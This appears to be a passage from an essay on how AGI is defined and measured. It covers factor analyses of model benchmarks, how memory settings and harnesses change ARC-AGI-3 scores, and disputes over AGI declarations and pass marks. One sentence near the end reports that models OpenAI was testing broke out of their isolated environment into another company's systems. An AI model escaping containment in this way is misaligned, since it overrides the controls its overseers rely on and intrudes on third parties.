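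In the same way, if everyone had an equally good memory, CHC theory would have no memory factor, even though people would still depend on their memories all day. A list of factors can therefore leave out abilities that nearly all people share. This is harmless when comparing people, but a machine may lack one of those abilities.

To learn which abilities vary together in machines, researchers have to analyse the scores of many models.

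### Factor analyses of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early study of this kind, covered 29 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, the study found three correlated factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. The researchers had expected a poor fit with so few models.

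Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they got by removing near-duplicates from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard. They sorted 12 tests into four CHC abilities (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge) and checked whether the models' scores fitted this structure. The analysis gave negative variances for two of the four abilities, which are impossible values. A structure with a general factor and a single factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably.

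| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor's share of variation | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 34 | 33%* | Language modelling, reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Knowledge and reading combined |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | A large leaderboard sample | 19 | 72%* | Four smaller ones |
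| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% | None large enough to keep |

The starred figures are shares of only the variation that the factors explain together, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

A strong general factor appears in most of these studies. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They suggest the correlation is higher partly because their tests were longer and models don't get tired. Their tests were also fairly similar, and none measured spatial ability.

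CHC's broad abilities mostly do not reappear in models' test scores. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. Its scores correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with those of the other two reasoning tests, but at 0.95 with those of WinoGrande, which was supposed to measure reading. This may be partly because HellaSwag was put in the wrong category, since it arguably tests common sense more than reasoning about new problems.

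*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the general factor and examines the remaining correlations. Competition mathematics then correlates with graduate-level science, and school-level word problems correlate with programming. The tests seem to group by the kind of work involved, either hard reasoning or step-by-step execution. This separates the two mathematics tests, which CHC theory would probably put together. The analysis covers 19 models, so the grouping might not hold in a new sample.

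The paper also treats the mostly negative correlations that remain as a sign of specialisation. Some of this is arithmetic. Removing a factor on which all *k* tests load about equally leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about

$$-\frac{1}{k-1} = -\frac{1}{4} = -0.25$$

for five tests. The paper's average was −0.24. The two positive clusters are therefore better evidence than the negative correlations.

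### What might produce the general factor

Researchers who tested children aged 4 to 18 on reading, arithmetic and puzzles would find a very strong general factor, because older children do better at all three. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Models have no comparable age, but they differ enormously in size and release date.

Model size explains part of the general factor, but most of the factor remains after adjusting for size or for improvement over time. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusted for size, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* instead removed the steady improvement over time, and the largest factor's share fell from 90%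 to 77%.

According to the thesis, its statistical model, which includes size, replaces the dominant factor with two of similar strength, accounting for 41% and 36% of the explained variation. But a version without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Both versions allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of each test, and this alone was apparently enough to break up the dominant factor. How dominant a general factor looks may therefore depend on how researchers treat the scores.

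Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation for correlated scores. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer who improves that collection may raise scores in law, history and programming at once. Developers also try to improve scores on many well-known benchmarks at the same time. Researchers can't separate these causes from a general ability to solve problems by looking only at correlations between the scores of finished models.

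An experiment could provide better evidence. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can alter a model's training and observe the effect, which psychologists can't do with people. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, give one of them extra mathematics, and see which scores rise. If only the mathematics scores rose, this would be evidence for a separate mathematical ability in models. If reasoning about law also improved, the two would seem to depend on something in common.

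### The dispute within psychology

Psychologists also disagree about what the general factor is in people. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability behind them. Suppose each test draws on ten independent mental processes that matter equally, and any two tests have five of these in common. The correlation between the two tests is then

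$$\frac{5}{10} = 0.5$$

Every pair of tests correlates positively, so factor analysis gives a general factor, although the mind in this example contains only small, separate processes.

Process overlap theory, a modern relative of this idea, emphasises processes that many tests share, such as controlling attention. On this view the general factor is more like a consumer price index, which summarises many prices but doesn't cause any of them to rise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the same distinction to models, where a general factor could come from a common mechanism or merely from shared data and the trend over time.

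The paper defends the general factor by citing evidence that different test batteries yield almost the same factor, with correlations above 0.95, and that this factor predicts school and job performance. Both findings are consistent with process overlap theory, since a useful index can also be stable and predictive.

Other critics accept the general factor but doubt CHC's broad abilities. The psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argue that independent analyses of intelligence tests often find fewer broad abilities than the publishers do, and that most of what the tests measure reliably is the general factor. John Wasserman objects to CHC's heavy reliance on factor analysis. The theory's defenders can point to other evidence, such as the fact that fluid reasoning usually begins to decline much earlier in adulthood than vocabulary does, which is hard to explain if the two are one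 ability.

That is a good reply about people, but it doesn't help with models, which don't age. Even if all psychologists accepted CHC theory, the question of measurement invariance would remain open.

### Using the categories as a checklist

Burnell and colleagues reply more simply that their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. They think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to machines, and that machines will probably turn out to have processes people lack. A list of human abilities can still be useful, just as an employer can usefully list fluent French and accurate bookkeeping as job requirements without a theory of how the brain does either.

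There is a good case for using human categories to decide what to test. If a system translates, plans and remembers as well as people do on a wide range of tasks, it can do those things, whatever happens inside it. A system that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a gap that most people don't have. Both claims are true even if models have no separate "memory" or "reasoning" factor.

Human abilities are correlated in ways that can't be assumed to hold for a model. A psychologist who knows that a woman has a large vocabulary can reasonably guess that she reads well, but someone testing a model has to test its reading separately.

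The argument that a weak ability must hold back the others is also doubtful for machines. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* bases its penalty for uneven scores partly on evidence that limited working memory and slow processing constrain reasoning and learning in people. Yet GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics despite low scores for working memory and speed. A heavy penalty may still be right, but justifying it requires evidence about how machines fail.

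The checklist also reduces the problem of invariance but does not remove it. A tester who gives a model 50 logic questions still wants to infer how it would do on other logic questions. Fifty varied questions may be enough for a person, but testing a model also requires the private questions and mixed formats that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

Finally, a checklist has to be complete, and a list based on differences between people may omit abilities they all share. This objection applies less to Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy than to Hendrycks and colleagues' list, because the taxonomy also draws on studies of patients with brain damage. An ability that every healthy person has can become obvious when a patient loses it.

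### Scales based on what tasks demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 rubrics based on what tasks can demand, instead of on differences between test-takers. *Scales++* (2025), which uses them to choose smaller sets of test questions, lists most of the dimensions, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, verbal comprehension, social cognition and five kinds of knowledge. The language model GPT-4o rated every question from 0 to 5 on each dimension. A question about drug doses, for instance, might get 4 for applied science, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for social cognition.

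These ratings show what a benchmark tests. A benchmark would be mislabelled as a reasoning test if most of its questions got 4 for knowledge and 1 for logical reasoning. A tester can also plot a model's success against the level of demand. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right at level 2 for natural science, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 10% at level 5, and the questions demand little else. The tester could put its ability at 4, the level where it succeeds half the time.

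This score doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, unlike the results of factor analysis. The framework also includes programs called assessors, which use the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed at a new task. If the predictions fail, the dimensions or the ratings need to change. Researchers rarely test human ability categories this way when they apply them to machines.

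Many of the scales' dimensions still resemble human abilities, so a machine could fail for a reason the scales don't cover. If a language model rates the questions, its ratings may not reflect what makes them hard for a different system. The scales also measure what a question demands rather than how well people perform, so anyone who wanted to use them to define AGI would first have to find out which levels people can reach.

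## Whether tools and added memory count

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. It scored 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings that control how much it can remember of its earlier moves and reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A score therefore measures a whole configuration, including the model, its instructions, its tools, any stored memories, the harness and the tester's budget.

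### Rules on tools

Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a model has each ability itself, so they turn off external tools when testing common sense, arithmetic, working memory for text, long-term memory storage and hallucinations. If a model could look up every fact, the hallucination test wouldn't show whether it makes facts up. They give no rule on tools for many other parts of the test, including the science and history exams.

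"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses one ability to make up for a serious weakness in another. One example is giving a model a very long input because it can't store memories. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. According to the paper, retrieval hides the model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training and its lack of memory of its own experiences. People who mistake such workarounds for real breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

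Their test allows search only for current affairs. A model whose parameters stopped changing last year has no record of who won last month's election, which a person would remember from the news. Search makes up for this missing memory, a kind of substitution they object to elsewhere.

Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test the whole system, note that the human brain also has distinct but connected modules. They admit that their approach is a bit like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator. They also accept that tools can invalidate some tests, since a system that searches the web for historical events doesn't show that it remembers them. At the very least, they want people in the comparison group to have the same tools as the AI.

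Both groups could therefore agree to turn off search for a history quiz. They are more likely to disagree about a memory feature that comes with the product.

### A model that keeps notes

Suppose a model with fixed parameters writes a text file at the end of each conversation and reads it at the start of the next. On Monday a user mentions that her sister is moving to Lisbon. On Tuesday she asks where her sister is moving, and the model answers correctly.

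Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a built-in memory store like this counts as an external tool. If it does, the model gets no points for memory storage. If it doesn't, text notes could plausibly earn about 6 of the 10 points, one each for remembering user preferences, named procedures, the gist of a story, past conversations, the exact wording of short passages, and lists of words. The other 4 points are for remembering faces, voices, films and diagrams, which are harder to put into words.

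With those 6 points, GPT-5 would have scored 63% instead of 57%. The choice matters far more if the ten scores are combined with a geometric mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily. GPT-5's result would then rise from 0% to 58%.

ChatGPT already had a memory feature when GPT-5 came out. Brodsky's *When AI remembers everything* describes it as the first feature that let a widely used AI assistant persistently recall information across conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5 a zero, so they either excluded the feature or found that it failed their tasks. Their objection to retrieval suggests they excluded it.

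Burnell and colleagues would count the notes as part of the system. They want testers to measure how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. But its percentile would depend on what the human sample could use. Suppose the task is to recall 20 words after two days, and the model reads all 20 from its file. It will be near the top of the sample if people without notes typically remember six. Giving everyone a notebook would be fair, but the task would then test note-taking instead of memory, and nearly everyone would get all 20, so it would no longer distinguish between them.

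The same system might do badly on learning, which Burnell and colleagues treat as a separate faculty. They note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, and they think AI systems should be able to retain new knowledge and skills over time.

### Telling notes from learning

If the model can no longer answer the question after the file is deleted, the information was in the file. That doesn't show whether the system had learned anything in the sense Hendrycks and colleagues care about. They suggest that a real long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters, and deleting that module would erase the memory too.

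Skills that are hard to write down make a better test. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares current models to a series of children learning the saxophone. Each child tries a piece once and leaves written notes for the next, who has never played. However good the notes are, this won't produce a musician. A model with fixed parameters starts each session as the next child does.

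In people, learning a skill through practice is separate from learning facts. Henry Molaison, who couldn't form new long-term memories after his surgery, got better with practice at tracing a star while looking in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. A model that relies on notes may do roughly the opposite, keeping a record of its practice without getting better at the skill.

A tester could let a system practise an unfamiliar game for ten sessions, then give its notes to a copy of the system saved before the first session. If the system has only been taking notes, the copy should play just as well. If the system plays better than the copy, it has learned something that isn't in the notes.

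Testers could also ask about details that seemed unimportant at the time, since a note-taker has to decide what to write down before knowing the question. People forget such details too, so this test needs human scores for comparison. The amount of experience also matters, because a file that works well after two days may be much less useful after six months. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the AGI score, points out that information disappears once it no longer fits in a model's context.

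Some developers want to put new knowledge into the model itself. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* introduces Engram, a start-up that wants to build a team's knowledge into a model's parameters, so that the model knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. This is a goal, not a test result, so it isn't evidence that newer systems would earn the points GPT-5 lost.

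### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026. It ran the model with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
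|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard harness, Astra has to decide what to write in its visible notes, which it carries forward through the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, the harness condenses the earlier material (compaction) so the model can keep using it. ARC Prize's testing policy leaves extra tools such as code execution off by default, so the large gap is mainly due to memory.

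Forgetting is expensive because of how the benchmark is scored. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the score for a completed level as

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{AI}}}\right)^2\right)$$

where *a* is the number of actions. If the human baseline is 30 actions and a model takes 60 because it repeats experiments it has forgotten, it gets only 25% for that level. It gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish.

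OpenAI had complained about this problem in July. The official harness then discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI argued that testers should turn on retained reasoning and compaction because it trains and sells its models with both. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its main point.

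Oddly, Astra also scored higher in the Standard results with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, it put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

### What each score can be compared with

The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal interface. On this harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores come from different harnesses. Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings comes from the public games, so it isn't directly comparable to the 99.9% either.

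The Provider Adapter score measures how well Astra plays the games when it uses the memory features OpenAI designed for it. This score is more relevant to customers who will use those features. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too.

Neither harness quite matches the conditions for people. ARC Prize's human participants had no scratch pad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, whereas the Standard harness gives a model written notes and takes away that continuity of thought. The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer basis for a comparison with people. Using it, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

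### Harnesses that contain part of the solution

People use notebooks and calculators, and employers rarely mind whether an accountant adds up figures in her head or with a calculator. If AGI means a system that can do what people do, there is a good case for letting it use ordinary tools too. The case for allowing a harness built for one test is much weaker.

A harness can show an ARC-AGI-3 game to the model as raw images, grids of symbols, summaries of the objects or lists of what changed after each move, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains. If the harness identifies the objects and lists the changes, the model doesn't have to do that part of the task itself.

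The Decoder reports that in one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness. According to the technology blog Noqta, the same approach scored 0% on another game. The people who built the harness evidently supplied much of the skill behind the first result. Noqta reports that Chollet would exclude harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allow general settings available to every customer. *ARC-AGI-3* puts results from specialised harnesses on a separate community leaderboard and warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

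This boundary moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* expects the best general ideas from harnesses to become part of the services that companies sell as models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. That technique began as an outside addition to GPT-3, and models now reason this way without a special harness.

Models can also build their own tools. In a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze game. It then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is better evidence of the model's ability than a result from a hand-crafted harness, because Astra wrote the tools for the game it was playing. ARC Prize still treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human participants couldn't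 run code.

Testers can limit the designers' help by fixing the harness before they choose the games, and by including games unlike those the designers practised on. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. An independent run on unpublished games would show how much of this improvement carries over to them.

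### Spending limits

A spending limit can change which system ranks first. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, while Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 per task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. A limit of $5 per task would rule out Poetiq's system in that form, and Claude Opus 4.5 would rank first of the two.

Astra scored better with the Provider Adapter even though those runs cost less at every level of reasoning effort, so higher spending doesn't explain the difference. For the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times faster. Every Astra run cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, and the cheapest cost $17,332. If ARC Prize had stopped each run at the limit, Astra might have left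 some games unfinished and scored lower with both harnesses.

People were much cheaper. ARC Prize paid each participant $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses. At that rate, the $18,817 spent on Astra's top score would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI limits a system's cost to five times that of human labour. The definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Google DeepMind set no cost limit, so a system could qualify under either while costing far more than the people it matches.

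## Whether the thresholds are arbitrary

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition lets an AGI cost up to five times as much as human labour. The institute could have defended a limit of three or ten times just as well. Google DeepMind could likewise have started its Expert level at the 85th percentile instead of the 90th.

Critics often call such thresholds arbitrary. Stated carefully, their objection has three premises:

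1. Several different cut-offs are equally reasonable.
2. These cut-offs give conflicting verdicts on the same system.
3. No evidence about the system, or about people, shows which cut-off is correct.

If all three are true, anyone who declares that a system is AGI is partly reporting a choice and not a discovery.

A definition of AGI needs both a measure and a threshold. Lowering the threshold for Google DeepMind's Expert level from the 90th percentile to the 85th would reclassify only the systems that score between the two. Chollet's definition uses a different measure, how efficiently a system learns, so it can classify systems differently wherever Google DeepMind sets its thresholds. Disagreements about what to measure are therefore harder to resolve than disagreements about thresholds.

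### Two systems under seven definitions

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already has human-level intelligence. They judge general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them), according to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for their university, UC San Diego. The table applies their standard and six others to two OpenAI models.

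| Definition | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's levels | No official rating | No official rating |
| Score from Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI (57%) | No official score |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Not AGI, since ARC Prize later said AGI still needed new ideas | ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | No official declaration | No official declaration, though OpenAI's president believes the company has reached AGI |
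| Easier Metaculus question | Not shown to qualify | Not shown to qualify |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No verdict from the panel | No verdict from the panel |
| Chen and colleagues' breadth and depth | Probably AGI (inferred) | Probably AGI (inferred) |

The definitions conflict more clearly on GPT-5 than on Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 well short of AGI, while the *Nature* comment implies that it qualified. Most of the definitions can't yet be applied to Astra because nobody has published the necessary tests. Some of the apparent arbitrariness therefore comes from missing evidence, which testers could supply.

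### The dispute over the *Nature* comment

Chen and colleagues start from the premise that individual people are generally intelligent, even though they make mistakes and can't do everything. They conclude that a machine needs only breadth and depth comparable to a person's, and doesn't have to be perfect, master every field or work like a brain. They think current language models meet this standard and are therefore generally intelligent.

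Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctorate-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve. They think the leading models have reached the first two.

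The comparison between people's gaps and machines' gaps is the weak step in the argument. Many people never learned calculus, but nearly every healthy person can remember last week, so a system that can't has an unusual gap. Chen and colleagues could answer that Henry Molaison couldn't form new long-term memories either, and few people would say he had stopped being generally intelligent. That is a good answer about memory alone, but it is less convincing for a system with several such gaps.

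Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make two objections in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. One is about facts and the other is about definitions.

The factual objection is that good test results don't show that a model copes with unfamiliar situations. Its proponents cite a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a firm judgement, while the models often stayed confident. Researchers can repeat this study with newer models, so evidence could settle this part of the dispute.

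The other objection is that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the original standard included autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, but Chen and colleagues don't count autonomy as part of intelligence. No experiment can show whether a system that only responds to requests should be called AGI.

The history of the term doesn't settle this either. The book that popularised it mentioned autonomous self-control, which supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. But they treat economic definitions as a recent change, even though Gubrud's 1997 definition already required that systems be able to replace people in industrial and military operations. They also object to definitions based only on behaviour, but the original standard they cite includes Legg and Hutter's definition, which scores an agent purely by the rewards it earns.

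A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Their comment concludes that we have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Someone could accept this and still reserve "AGI" for a system that meets a stricter standard, such as a full score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

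### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI but that users could decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Brockman also pointed to Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that ARC Prize saw "meaningful progress towards generalisation" in the model but did not claim that it was AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS that the games measure only a specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

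ARC Prize and Brockman disagree about what the scores establish. They don't dispute the scores themselves, which ARC Prize produced, although the figure varies greatly with the harness. ARC Prize has the better argument under its own definition, because that definition covers every skill a human can learn and a set of games is a small sample of those skills.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

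Huang had already declared in March that AGI had been achieved. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him about an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. A March article in Fortune (2026) reports that Huang thought this was already possible and noted that Fridman hadn't said the company must *stay* that valuable. An AI that built a briefly popular app could pass this test and still be unable to do most office jobs. TechSpot reports that Huang has also called the AGI milestone senseless.

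Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, but has since argued from ten requirements in a bet, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. A bet can have its own terms, so Marcus hasn't necessarily contradicted himself. But he could have disputed Huang's claim using the definition he co-wrote, which requires a score of 100%, because nobody has published a score for Astra.

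Brockman and ARC Prize would probably still disagree if they accepted all the same test results, so their dispute is mainly about definitions. Chen and Marcus would disagree less if they accepted the same results, because part of their dispute is about how well models handle new situations.

### Values in the choice of tasks and people

A deeper criticism is that people build their values into their definitions of AGI. They have to choose which tasks count and whose performance sets the standard. Test results can show how well a system does a task but not whether the task matters, so whoever writes the definition must decide which abilities are worth having.

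Suppose one definition requires a system to do the paid work of accountants, programmers and lawyers, while another also requires it to comfort a bereaved friend and settle a quarrel between children. A system that is excellent at office work but bad with people meets the first definition and not the second. Someone who chooses the first because it is easier to score has still decided to leave out abilities that many people value highly.

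This is a convincing argument that no definition is neutral, but it doesn't show that all definitions are equally good, because a definition can suit one purpose better than another. For example, a labour ministry that wants to predict unemployment has good reason to concentrate on paid work.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, goes further and argues that the AI research community should give up AGI as its overall goal. The argument has roughly these premises:

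- A field should choose goals that have good scientific, engineering or social reasons behind them.
- Researchers mean different things by AGI, partly because they have different values.
- A shared name hides these differences, so researchers don't have to defend the particular goal they are pursuing.
- A better definition wouldn't solve this, because "intelligence" and "generality" attract hype however carefully researchers define them.

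Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say that vague goals make bad science easier, because a researcher can interpret almost any result as progress. They worry that generality lets developers postpone decisions about what a system is for, and that a few wealthy companies choose the goal while most of the people it affects have no say. They recommend many specific goals instead of one.

They consider the reply that researchers should simply define AGI better, and they credit Morris and colleagues with making disagreements explicit. They also concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the problems. Their main answer is that people want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, and unifying the field conflicts with having many goals.

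This is a better argument against pursuing AGI than against measuring it. An economist can measure inflation without wanting more of it. A detailed profile can even help researchers choose specific goals. For example, GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage points to a specific problem to work on. But once developers compete for a published score, raising it becomes a goal, whether or not the measure's designers wanted this.

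### Does anything happen at the threshold?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that reaching AGI would have little immediate effect under any definition. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, compares AGI with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it quickly affected the war. They argue that people could doubt whether AGI had been reached, and that its effects would not come quickly.

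Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a milestone matters only if crossing it changes what people should do. They also argue that the effects of AI depend on much more than the system's abilities. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, which took decades with electricity and computers. People also decide how much power to give a system. For instance, an AI could design excellent medical experiments, but it couldn't replace a medical researcher if society didn't let it experiment on people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

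They also find a flaw in each of three ways to define AGI. Economic effects depend on the world as much as on the system, so nobody can check in a laboratory whether a system meets a definition based on them. Definitions based on human-like understanding are hard to test because researchers can't easily observe a system's inner workings. Benchmarks are easy to apply, but developers can improve the scores without making a system more useful.

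AI Snake Oil is persuasive about the label, but its claim about businesses was too strong, since an AGI declaration would have ended some of Microsoft's rights under its October 2025 contract terms. The argument also relies on slow adoption, and some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reports that OpenAI later slowed Astra's release to add safety testing because the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

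A threshold for a specific ability can give a developer a reason to act before a system is in wide use. This fits part of the essay's argument, because OpenAI acted on a cybersecurity threshold rather than a definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that AI might one day improve itself rapidly, and want early warning of this. They point out that AGI could arrive long before or long after such self-improvement.

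### How examiners set a pass mark

A cut-off can be useful even if another would have been equally reasonable. The theory test for car drivers in Great Britain has 50 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 43. Few people would think a candidate who scores 43 is a different kind of driver from one who scores 42. But examiners need a pass mark, and if they publish it, all candidates are held to the same standard and know what to aim for.

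According to this reply, the evidence does not determine exactly one mark, but a mark can still have value if examiners choose it openly, for a stated purpose and before they see the results.

Examiners also have formal methods for choosing a mark. One of the best known comes from the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. For each question, every expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates. With *J* experts and *n* questions, it is

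$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} p_{ij}$$

where *p* is expert *j*'s estimate for question *i*. Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The pass mark is 2.4 out of 4, or 60%. The experts' individual totals range from 55% to 65%, which shows how much the mark depends on who is on the panel. In practice, panels often discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did and then estimate again.

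None of the main AGI frameworks seems to have used Angoff's method or a similar one. The OECD came closest, because its experts described each level and judged systems against the descriptions, but they didn't estimate how a borderline system would score. Google DeepMind's 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles seem to have been chosen as convenient round numbers.

Hendrycks and colleagues could use the method fairly easily. A panel would estimate the chance that someone who only just counts as a well-educated adult would earn each point. If the estimates added up to 80, the pass mark for AGI would be 80% instead of 100%, and this would fit their definition better. But a system could then pass with no long-term memory, so the panel would also have to set a minimum for each ability. Testing real adults would be better, since experts can be wrong about what people can do.

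Angoff's method can't determine which test to use. A panel could set a passing score for Chollet's puzzles and another for the CHC-based battery, and a system could still pass one and fail the other.

### Levels and fixed definitions

Morris and colleagues reduce the importance of any single cut-off by using several levels. Suppose a system is at the 87th percentile on every task. If AGI began at the 90th percentile, lowering the cut-off to the 85th would change the system from "not AGI" to "AGI". With levels, the same change would only move it from Competent to the next level, Expert.

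Levels don't remove the arbitrary choices, since each level needs its own cut-off. People who need a yes-or-no answer will also pick one level and treat it as the real threshold. Morris and colleagues encourage this slightly by saying that Competent AGI is closest to what most people have meant by "AGI".

Fixing a definition in advance also stops enthusiasts from loosening it, or sceptics from tightening it, after they see a new model's results. The easier Metaculus question requires a system to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, which looks like an odd choice today, but forecasters have known about the requirement since 2020.

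Researchers may still have good reasons to revise a definition, such as errors in the answer key. They can do this fairly if they publish a new version, explain the changes, apply the new version only to later systems, and keep reporting results under the old one.

### Judging the definitions themselves

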